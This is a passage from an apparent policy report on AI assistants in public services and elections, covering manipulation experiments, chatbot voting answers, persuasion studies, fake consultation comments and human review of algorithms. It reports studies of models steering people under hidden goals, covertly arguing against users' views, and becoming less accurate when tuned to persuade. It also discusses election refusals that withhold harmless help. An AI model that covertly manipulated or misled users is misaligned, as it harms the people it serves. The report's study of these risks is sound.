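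Results differed by subject and country. In finance, both versions changed more beliefs than the cards and persuaded more people to invest, and instructions to manipulate helped only to strengthen views people already held. In health, the version told to manipulate reversed more beliefs than the cards did, but the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing ones. Responses in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. An authority therefore cannot assume that a reassuring result for investment advice in one country applies to benefits advice in another.

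The finding about hidden goals is the most important one for public bodies. Instructing a model to promote one outcome was enough to produce some manipulative cues, and on policy questions it influenced people about as much as explicitly instructing the model to manipulate them. By analogy, telling an assistant to "encourage claimants to accept the decision" is dangerous even if its instructions also forbid deception.

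### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Some manipulative cues may backfire. In the DeepMind study, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while attacks on other groups were associated with more change in beliefs. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly when a participant was already resisting.

Counting cues can also miss effective manipulation. The eight cues do not include leaving out a relevant fact, so an assistant that never told people they could request a review could get a perfect score while many of them lost the chance. Measuring changes in belief, by contrast, counts fair persuasion as well as manipulation. The study had no group that received balanced information, so it cannot fully separate the effects of manipulation from those of one-sided but honest argument.

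An authority can partly solve this by using fictional cases for which specialists know the right decision. It could ask volunteers to imagine that they are the claimant, give half of them strong cases and half weak ones, and randomly assign them to a neutral leaflet or an assistant. The table shows invented results for a leaflet and two different assistants:

| Source of advice | Strong cases: request a review | Weak cases: request a review | All cases |
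|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral leaflet | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Informative assistant | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Discouraging assistant | 45% | 15% | 30% |

The informative assistant doesn't change the total number of requests but helps many more people make the right choice. The discouraging assistant reduces requests in both groups, including from people who would have won. The authority needs about 170 volunteers with strong cases for each source of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 60% to 45%.

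Volunteers have less to lose than real claimants and may be less anxious, so the experiment could underestimate the effect of a frightening reply, but testing such replies on real claimants would be unethical. The authority should also check the transcripts for manipulative replies that did not change anyone's choice.

### Evidence from official services

The clearest public examples of deceptive design come from ordinary websites. In August 2020, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told a Miami television station that the state's unemployment website seemed to have been built with pointless obstacles so that people would give up. DeSantis had a motive to blame his predecessor, who was governor when the site launched, and bad design can create the same obstacles by accident. The effect on someone who abandons a valid claim is the same whether or not the obstacles were deliberate.

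Suppliers can have their own reasons to steer people. Under an agreement with the US tax authority, software companies offered free tax filing to people on lower incomes. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Intuit, which makes TurboTax, had added code that hid its free page from search engines, while advertising another product that charged many users. Intuit agreed in 2022 to pay $141 million to settle claims by the states, without admitting wrongdoing.

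There is much less evidence about AI assistants in public services. New York City's chatbot gave harmful advice, but its known failures were false answers, with no sign that it had been designed or had learned to steer people. Laboratory experiments show that a model can influence people's decisions, and the website cases show that public services can discourage or divert people. Neither shows how often assistants in public services manipulate people. To find out, researchers would need access to transcripts and records of what people did after the conversations.

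### Reducing the risk

Wording about rights should be neutral and written in advance. When someone asks about a refusal, the software can add a passage stating the right to a review, the deadline and where to get independent advice. Staff should show it only where it is relevant, because people soon stop reading a notice that appears under every answer. The assistant can still give advice. If it spots the carer's uncounted hours, it should tell him and explain its reasons so that he can check them.

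The alternatives should be equally visible. If accepting a decision takes one click, requesting a review should not take six. If the assistant asks "Are you sure?" before a person challenges a decision, it should ask the same before that person gives up the right to challenge it.

People also need a way to reach a member of staff, especially when they are distressed or about to lose money or a home. The assistant should pass on the conversation, with the person's permission, so that they do not have to repeat themselves. Telling people that they are talking to AI helps but is not enough. According to the Commission's guidelines, some people cannot resist a manipulative technique even when they are aware of it.

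Finally, staff targets and supplier contracts should not reward discouraging people from seeking help, claiming or appealing. If an authority pays a supplier for each call or appeal avoided, the supplier profits when people give up. The authority could instead pay for correct answers and completed tasks, and track how many eligible people claim and how many reviews succeed. It should also record every change to the assistant's instructions and repeat the tests after each one, because one added sentence about reducing appeals could undo the other safeguards.

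## Protecting elections and public consultations

An authority can rewrite its own assistant's instructions, but most voters who ask AI about an election use commercial chatbots that officials do not control. Election offices can still test those chatbots' answers to voters' questions, and regulators can estimate how much the chatbots could shift public opinion. AI also makes it easy to fabricate footage and supporters in campaign advertising and public consultations.

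### Answers about voting rules

AI Democracy Projects (2024) brought together more than 40 election officials and AI experts, who put 26 voter questions to five AI models. PBS reported that they rated more than half of the answers inaccurate.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, ran the most detailed test before the November 2026 US midterms. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six newer models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. Fifteen questions were ordinary ones, such as how to vote by mail, and five contained a false or disputed claim. Seven analysts graded the replies to the ordinary questions against reference answers that the researchers wrote from official sources.

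In English, 71% of those replies were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter could need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. Most of the gap came from omissions, such as a missing deadline.

Many of the errors concerned rules that had recently changed. For Arizona, five of the six models gave the deadline for fixing a signature problem as five business days after the election, but the 2026 deadline was five calendar days. Because the election was on a Tuesday, a voter who relied on the wrong answer could have missed the deadline by two days.

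The wording of the questions also mattered. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number but still counts a ballot without it if the signature matches. When the researchers asked directly about the number, 10 of the models' 12 replies explained this rule, compared with 4 of 36 when the questions were about postal voting more generally. An election office that tests chatbots should therefore include broad questions from people who do not know which rule might cause them problems.

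The models did much better with false claims, refuting 91% of them in English. But most of these were well-known controversies that journalists had already checked, so the result may not hold for a new rumour about one polling station.

Other tests in 2026 produced very different error rates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search, compared with error rates of 7–8% a few months earlier. Consultants at Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots in October and found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% could mislead a voter. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

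These results do not necessarily conflict. States United asked mostly about three states and counted omissions separately. Omissions were common, and ChatGPT left candidates out of 89% of its answers about who was running for governor. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with changing rules, asked each question only once and reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer versions. None of the figures is a general error rate for chatbots, and an office learns more by testing chatbots on the rules in its own area.

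Questions that depend on a voter's address are even harder for chatbots. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), *The Washington Post* had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across every US county. The guides did not name the congressional district 48% of the time, and 22% of those that named one got it wrong, so about 41% of all the guides named the correct district.

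### Official pages that chatbots can find

The cheapest remedy is to publish correct answers where chatbots will retrieve them. In the ten-state test, 60% of the sources the models cited for ordinary questions were from government sites. When a model cited nothing, only a third of its answers were complete.

De la Fuente and colleagues advise officials to remove expired pages and old PDFs, let search software read their sites, and regularly ask the main chatbots common questions. If several chatbots make the same mistake, the cause may be an old page that the office can correct within minutes. Arizona fits this pattern, since no model gave accurate and complete answers to more than 70% of the questions there.

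Good official pages cannot prevent every error. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships to obtain verified election data, but Schaul and Duncan still found serious mistakes. ChatGPT placed a Georgia county in the wrong district, citing a small website that is run by an individual and labels much of its content as AI-generated.

Unlike publishing better pages, forcing chatbots to use only official sources would restrict speech, because it would shut out civic groups and journalists who explain disputed rules or criticise how officials apply them. It also might not improve accuracy much. In the ten-state test, government sites made up 95% of the citations from GPT-5.5, the most accurate model, but only 38% of those from Gemini, which came a close second.

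### Advice on which party to choose

Voting advice needs a different test, because there is no official answer. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat) 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked them for advice. It compared the replies with two established Dutch voting tools, which match people's answers to about 30 questions with the parties' positions (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025).

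The chatbots put either Geert Wilders's right-wing PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says the chatbots almost never put certain other parties first, even when a profile exactly matched those parties' views. The profiles represented every party equally, regardless of size, so the 56% shows a strong bias but does not measure how many real voters would have received bad advice.

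A German study suggests that such advice can also help. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election. The information covered taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, along with how much each issue mattered to the voter. The researchers then measured how well a party fitted each person:

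fit = −(sum over the issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

A score of zero is a perfect match. Suppose a voter gives immigration an importance of 5, and taxes and climate 2 each. Party A is one step away from her on every issue, so it scores −(5 + 2 + 2), or −9. Party B agrees with her completely on taxes and climate but is four steps away on immigration, so it scores −20. Party A is therefore the better match.

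Gemini recommended a party that fitted better than the one they had chosen for a slim majority of voters, and one that fitted worse for just over 10%. People with little education or little interest in politics gained the most. Gemini's recommendation matched that of a formula based on experts' ratings of the parties for nearly 70% of voters. But it recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and BSW.

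A chatbot can improve many individual choices and still distort an election, because its mistakes tend to favour the same parties every time. Uninformed voters make mistakes in several directions, and some of these cancel out. The study also leaves out good reasons for a vote other than the three policies, such as a candidate's honesty.

The Dutch authority wants providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, compared this to chatbots' refusals to help people make weapons. Refusals would prevent biased advice, but they would mainly take help away from people who know little about politics. Existing voting tools mostly attract users who are young, highly educated and already interested in politics, according to Atkinson and Saproza. Blocking is also unreliable. Bot Mutiny notes that four of the five chatbots NPR tested listed candidates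 to vote for when pushed.

An AI system that refuses some election questions can easily end up refusing harmless ones too. During the States United study, Google began replacing many of its written answers about elections with lists of links. The written answers had mentioned the state's official election site 56% of the time. The lists had no explanation, so voters had to work out for themselves which of nearly ten links to trust.

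A better compromise is for chatbots to explain what each party proposes, cite its manifesto and direct people to a transparent voting tool, without recommending a party. Wahl.Chat, a German chatbot built for the 2025 election, relies on manifestos and tells users when a party has not addressed their question. A government's own assistant should never recommend a party, since the ministers who control it are usually candidates.

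### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Much larger experiments have tested whether a chatbot instructed to change people's minds can do so. In *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported that a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. According to the research news site PsyPost, this is considerably more than a typical video advertisement achieves. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) likewise found that recent models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

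Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in *Science* in 2025 with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political positions. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. Argyle et al. (2025) also found little evidence that tailored messages or dialogue worked much better than a single generic message.

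In 2026 Hackenburg's team compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had participants discuss British policy issues by text message and rate their agreement before and after. The table shows the average change compared with a chat about something non-political:

| Persuader | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
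|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost at once. The limited AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across the groups, the number of claims closely tracked the amount of persuasion. This is only a correlation, but together with the effect of the limits, it suggests that the unrestricted AI was more persuasive largely because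 it presented more information.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less so. In the *Science* experiments, though, the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A campaign that adjusts a chatbot only to win votes could therefore make it misleading, even if nobody instructed it to lie.

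### Why a laboratory effect is not a changed election

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics. Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. Then, for eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used the normal chatbot, and at the end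 some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was within the margin of error. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert version seldom had an opening. It raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such discussions. The overall effect of a message can be written as:

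overall effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

Covert instructions had an overall effect of about 0.05 on a five-point scale of support. They increased the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those reached was about 0.09 (0.05 ÷ 0.51, allowing for rounding). The open conversation had an effect of 0.49, so a passing remark was much weaker than a full discussion, even for people who heard it.

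The same reasoning shows why a large laboratory result may barely affect an election. Imagine a referendum with a million voters, 5% of whom have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot months beforehand. If it moves their votes by 21 points, the campaign gains 10,500 votes at first. If about 14% of the effect lasts until polling day, as in Hackenburg's follow-up, roughly 1,500 votes remain, or 0.15% of the total. That could decide a very close contest but not most, and the other side may also have a chatbot.

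Politics is also a rare subject in conversations with AI. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. The share could rise, particularly among young people. In a Dutch survey described by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 6% of those aged 55 and over.

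The experiment covered one little-discussed policy, and participants knew they were in a study. A company might have a larger effect by training its model to persuade or by steering many topics at once. But either approach would leave traces in the answers, which regulators can look for by asking the main chatbots a fixed set of political questions every week and checking for sudden changes. In the experiment, participants who used the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

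### AI-made advertising, labels and provenance marks

Campaigns can use AI to generate advertising images in place of stock footage, or to make deepfakes, which are realistic fabrications of real people. In the November 2026 US midterms, many advertisements made with AI were not labelled as such. The exact share is hard to measure because researchers are more likely to miss a convincing fake if it has no label.

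An "AI-generated" label shows viewers how a political advertisement was made, but it may not make the message less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points, and labelling them "AI-generated" made no difference, although most readers believed the label. This is reasonable, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. The experiment did not test labels on fabricated videos, from which viewers learn something more important, that the event never took place.

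Patchy labelling may even mislead voters. If they learn to look for a label and most AI-made advertisements have none, they may take the unlabelled ones as real. A duty to label every use of AI would also burden small campaigns that used it only to clean up sound or translate a leaflet. A narrower rule could cover only realistic scenes that show real people saying or doing things they never said or did, with a clear exception for obvious satire.

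A camera or editing program can attach a signed provenance record that shows where a file came from and how someone changed it. Other software can then detect whether anyone has since altered the file or its record. An image generator can also hide a faint pattern, called a watermark, in the picture itself. An election office could sign its announcements so that journalists can quickly expose a fake one.

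A missing provenance mark does not show that a video is false. Screenshots usually lose the signed record, some AI tools add no mark, and most genuine footage has none. If platforms hid unmarked material, they would also hide genuine recordings from ordinary witnesses. Naming the maker could endanger an anonymous critic or whistleblower, so the mark should identify the tool and the edits without requiring a name.

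### Comments from people who never sent them

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in southern California, voted 7–5 against new clean-air rules. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. According to Canary Media, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation found that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an advocacy company whose platform uses AI, to deliver the comments.

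The agency became suspicious after examining the emails' language and technical data. Staff asked about 175 of the supposed senders whether they had written the emails. Only five replied, and three of them said they had not, according to Planning Magazine. The agency did not establish that AI had written the comments. A spokeswoman said there were too few replies to draw a definite conclusion and could not comment on whether the campaign had influenced the board, Government Technology reported.

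Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, and California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general for one, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club supported the rules, so it has an interest in the outcome. But the five replies give almost no information about how many of the 20,000 comments were false. The false share of the sample would be 2% if all 170 people who did not answer had sent their comments, and 99% if none had.

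The agency's sample was large enough, but too few people replied. It would be better to choose 300 names at random, contact them by post and telephone as well as email, and send reminders. Suppose 200 people answer and 60 of them deny sending a comment. The estimate would then be 30%, give or take about 6 percentage points. The share of false comments among all 300 could be anywhere from 20% to 53%, depending on how many of the other 100 were genuine, and even 20% would be a serious problem.

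Agencies should ask the person named on a comment, "Did you send this comment or allow someone to send it for you?" The abuse is using someone's name without permission. Many people sign letters that a campaign group drafted, and AI can help residents who write poorly or speak another language to take part. Software for detecting AI-written text cannot show whether the named person agreed, and using it would cast suspicion on people who used an AI assistant honestly.

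Sampling places little burden on participants because officials contact only a few hundred of them, though a letter from a public authority may unsettle some. Identity checks affect everybody. After the South Coast case, the agency began to consider making commenters verify that they are human. A confirmation link sent by email is easy to use and would stop the crudest impersonation, but a determined campaign can create thousands of email accounts. An identity document requirement would be much harder to cheat, but it would exclude people who have no suitable document and deter tenants or employees who fear that a landlord or employer will see their names.

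An agency could confirm email addresses by default, keep them out of the published record, and accept anonymous comments that offer evidence or arguments. It could use stronger checks only when it plans to cite the number of supporters. Most consultations are not votes, so officials can group identical messages and answer each distinct argument once. Sending 20,000 copies of a message would then gain its sponsor little, but a resident could still change the rule by submitting a new fact about local air quality.

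## What experiments show about human reviewers

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on an official noticing when the software is wrong. The Department for Work and Pensions defended its advances model partly on the grounds that a caseworker makes every decision, and councils expect social workers to correct AI-written notes. Researchers have tested in laboratories, job centres and courts whether people catch such errors.

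### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict fully automated decisions, and others leave the final decision to an official's discretion. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can override the system, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular result, such as a judge reading a defendant's risk score, and excludes audits and public control of the system.

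Green argues that people cannot reliably review an algorithm's advice. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and often trust a wrong recommendation more when it comes with an explanation. Part of the problem is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. This can be harder than making a prediction unaided.

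If that is right, a rule requiring oversight can do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts the blame to junior staff. Green describes a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Senior officials had chosen to use the software, but it was the detective and the commanding officer who faced discipline.

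Courts can make the same mistake. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, the reoffending tool discussed earlier, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be good enough for that purpose.

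Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to win public approval. This remedy makes sense even if the evidence on reviewers is mixed. The claim that oversight gives false comfort is easier to challenge because it depends on how often reviewers fail.

### Three different failures

Reviewers can accept too much of a system's advice (automation bias), reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion), or accept advice more readily when it fits a prejudice (selective adherence). A remedy for one of these failures can worsen another. For example, telling staff to be more sceptical may reduce automation bias but lead them to reject more good advice.

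Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong. The table compares three imaginary reviewers:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong advice caught | Right advice rejected | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides one in five at random | 200 | 20 | 180 | 740 |
| Checks with some skill | 90 | 60 | 30 | 930 |

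The second reviewer overrides most often and does the most damage, so a high override rate is no proof of good oversight. If *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, *c* the share of wrong advice the reviewer catches and *r* the share of right advice the reviewer rejects, review increases the number of correct decisions only if:

*c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*)

If 10% of the advice is wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors, *r* must stay below about 6.7%. If only 2% is wrong, the limit falls to about 1.2%. Reviewing a more accurate system therefore requires more restraint. The formula weights all mistakes equally, so an agency that considers one kind worse, such as stopping a rightful payment, should give it more weight.

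Selective adherence can be invisible in these totals. For example, a fraud model might flag 100 native-born claimants and 100 immigrants, with 20 wrong flags in each group. A reviewer might then clear 10 of the wrongly flagged native-born claimants but only 2 of the wrongly flagged immigrants. Review would reduce the number of honest people under investigation from 40 to 28, but it would also create a gap between the groups, because 18 of those 28 would be immigrants.

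### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

In one of the largest experiments on this question, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The "applicants" were members of the public who had already done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

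Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and could see the applicants' sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The researchers paid the recruiters according to how many sums a chosen applicant had solved, and the bankers according to how much a chosen applicant had repaid. One group decided alone. A second got advice from a "generic" AI that took account of sex and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both traits. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

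Participants chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the AI's preference was strongest. Random choice would have given 50%. The rate was similar for the fair and the generic AI.

Ignoring the advice led to worse results. Bankers with the generic AI received about 110 units back on each loan of 100, roughly what their colleagues earned without AI, but would have received about 120 if they had followed every recommendation. Recruiters chose people who solved about 60 sums, while the recommended applicants solved 65. These losses may be overstated, because the researchers built the models from the same applicants' results and had no separate group to test them on.

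The advice had only a weak influence, but it still changed who was chosen. According to the conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, professionals without AI tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. One passage of the longer report says instead that both versions reduced gender discrimination. The two accounts agree that the generic AI moved choices towards men, but differ on whether men ended up favoured.

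On nationality, the generic AI reduced Italians' chances. The fair AI did not increase discrimination against Italians, but it also did not remove the German professionals' existing preference for Germans. A fair model therefore does not guarantee fair decisions when the people choosing whether to follow it have their own preferences.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched theirs. This pattern, which resembles selective adherence, could arise even if participants ignored the advice. For example, a recruiter who always picks the German applicant will agree more often with an AI that favours Germans than with one that ignores nationality. The researchers' own comparison supports this simpler explanation. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI, so their prejudice persisted,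 but the advice does not appear to have amplified it.

The EU Policy Lab (2024), which ran the experiment, first reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". It later wrote in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that they were "just as likely to follow" advice whether or not the AI was fair. Both statements are accurate, but someone who read only the second might think that overseers usually did what the AI recommended.

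Participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, and those with the generic AI rated it as no less fair, despite the warning. In interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they would generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions were right.

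### Participants who copied a biased recommendation

An American experiment produced nearly the opposite result. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online to screen job applicants. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and was included to catch participants who were not paying attention.

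The first round had no AI. In the next three, in random order, participants saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked similar résumés, and also reversed it to see whether people would follow a bias against white applicants. Because a participant had to choose three people, a suitable selection always contained more people from one group than the other. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

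| Recommendation | Chance that a participant chose more white applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favours white applicants | 75% |
| Severely favours white applicants | 90% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. They followed the severe bias in most of their choices but resisted it a little, since full agreement would have given 100% and 0%. Even people who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a white majority when the AI severely favoured the other group. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

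No participant was unreasonable to follow the AI. The applicants were equally good, so a recommendation was a convenient tie-breaker, and a single list with two white applicants does not prove bias. As with flagged benefit claims, the bias is visible only across many choices, so even a conscientious official who reviews files one at a time cannot be expected to detect it.

Wilson and colleagues also gave some participants an implicit association test before the screening. The test measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test appeared to increase the selection of applicants who defied racial stereotypes by about 13%. However, none of the comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that such training reduces bias.

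Several differences might explain why the Americans followed the advice and the Europeans did not. The European professionals earned more for choosing well, faced applicants who really differed, and had stated their own preferences before they saw any recommendation. The Americans received a flat fee, had little time, and had no good reason to prefer one suitable applicant to another. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so the cause is uncertain. But in both experiments, biased advice changed decisions that people controlled, by a small amount in one and a very large amount in the other.

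### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc designed three experiments in the Netherlands to distinguish automation bias from selective adherence. In the first two, described in an early version of the work (Alon-Barkat, 2021), participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the human expert, so these two experiments showed no sign of automation bias.

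The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened whether the advice came from the human expert or the algorithm, which suggests that the prejudice did not depend on the source. An algorithm could still make the problem worse by supplying such predictions for thousands of people and making each one look neutral.

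The third experiment used civil servants, and this time Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc found no selective adherence. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal had recently made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal. Civil servants might also differ from the public for other reasons, or might have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Still, the finding shows that officials do not always adhere selectively.

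Reviewers can also readily accept advice because it matches their professional opinion, even when prejudice plays no part. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports that Dutch police officers were more willing to trust and follow AI recommendations that agreed with their own judgement. This filters out bad advice when the officers' judgement is sound, but if they and the model make the same mistake, perhaps because the model learned from their past decisions, agreement will make everyone more confident in it.

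### What happened in job centres and courts

Office conditions can discourage overrides even when the rules permit them. In 2014 Poland began using 24 items of information about each unemployed person to assign them one of three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. People in the third group, about 30% of the total, often had a disability, a chronic illness or an addiction, and job centres offered them little. Clerks could change the profile the computer assigned, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in early figures they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

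That figure alone does not show how many errors clerks missed, because a good reviewer would also override very few profiles if nearly all of them were right. Clerks accepted almost every result mostly because they lacked time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. They did so even though, in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

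Some offices treated the computer's answer as final, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment. Some clerks may have adjusted results to suit the person in front of them. Clerks could perhaps influence the profile without recording an override, because they translated each person's answers into fixed options, such as one of 22 obstacles to finding work. AlgorithmWatch notes that the national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. After the Constitutional Court ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

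In studies that Green cites from several American jurisdictions, judges, by contrast, frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The first pattern is algorithm aversion, at least towards lenient advice, and the second resembles selective adherence. But departing from the score is not necessarily an error, because a judge may know something it omits, such as a threat to a witness.

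In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge an algorithm's risk assessment in a random selection of cases and withheld it in the others. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that the algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail. Following the algorithm alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's, with or without the advice. This counts against the assumption that the algorithm predicts better than the human reviewer.

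Police have been more trusting. In trials of live facial recognition in London, officers judged computer-generated matches to be correct three times as often as they were, according to research that Green cites. The findings on clerks, judges and police officers show that knowing people can override a system is little help in predicting how they will use that power.

### Child-welfare staff who caught errors

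The best-known evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. A model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, gives them a risk score based on public records. For a time, a technical fault caused some of the model's inputs to be miscalculated, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. Researchers could therefore compare how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores in real cases.

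*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, reports that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. Staff did not catch every error.

The staff had heard the caller's allegation, which the model's score did not take into account, and they could look up the family's records themselves. If a caller describes a young child left alone overnight, the tool may still show a very low score because the family rarely appears in public records. The worker can see that the score is a poor guide to this call without understanding the model. Conversely, a family with a long record may receive a high score even when the caller complains only about untidy clothes.

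A later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), suggests that staff also reduced a racial gap. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared four years of decisions with those the algorithm alone would have made. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation was 20% under the algorithm and 9% under the workers. This shows that people can reduce a system's unequal effects as well as add to them, though it does not prove that the workers' decisions were more accurate.

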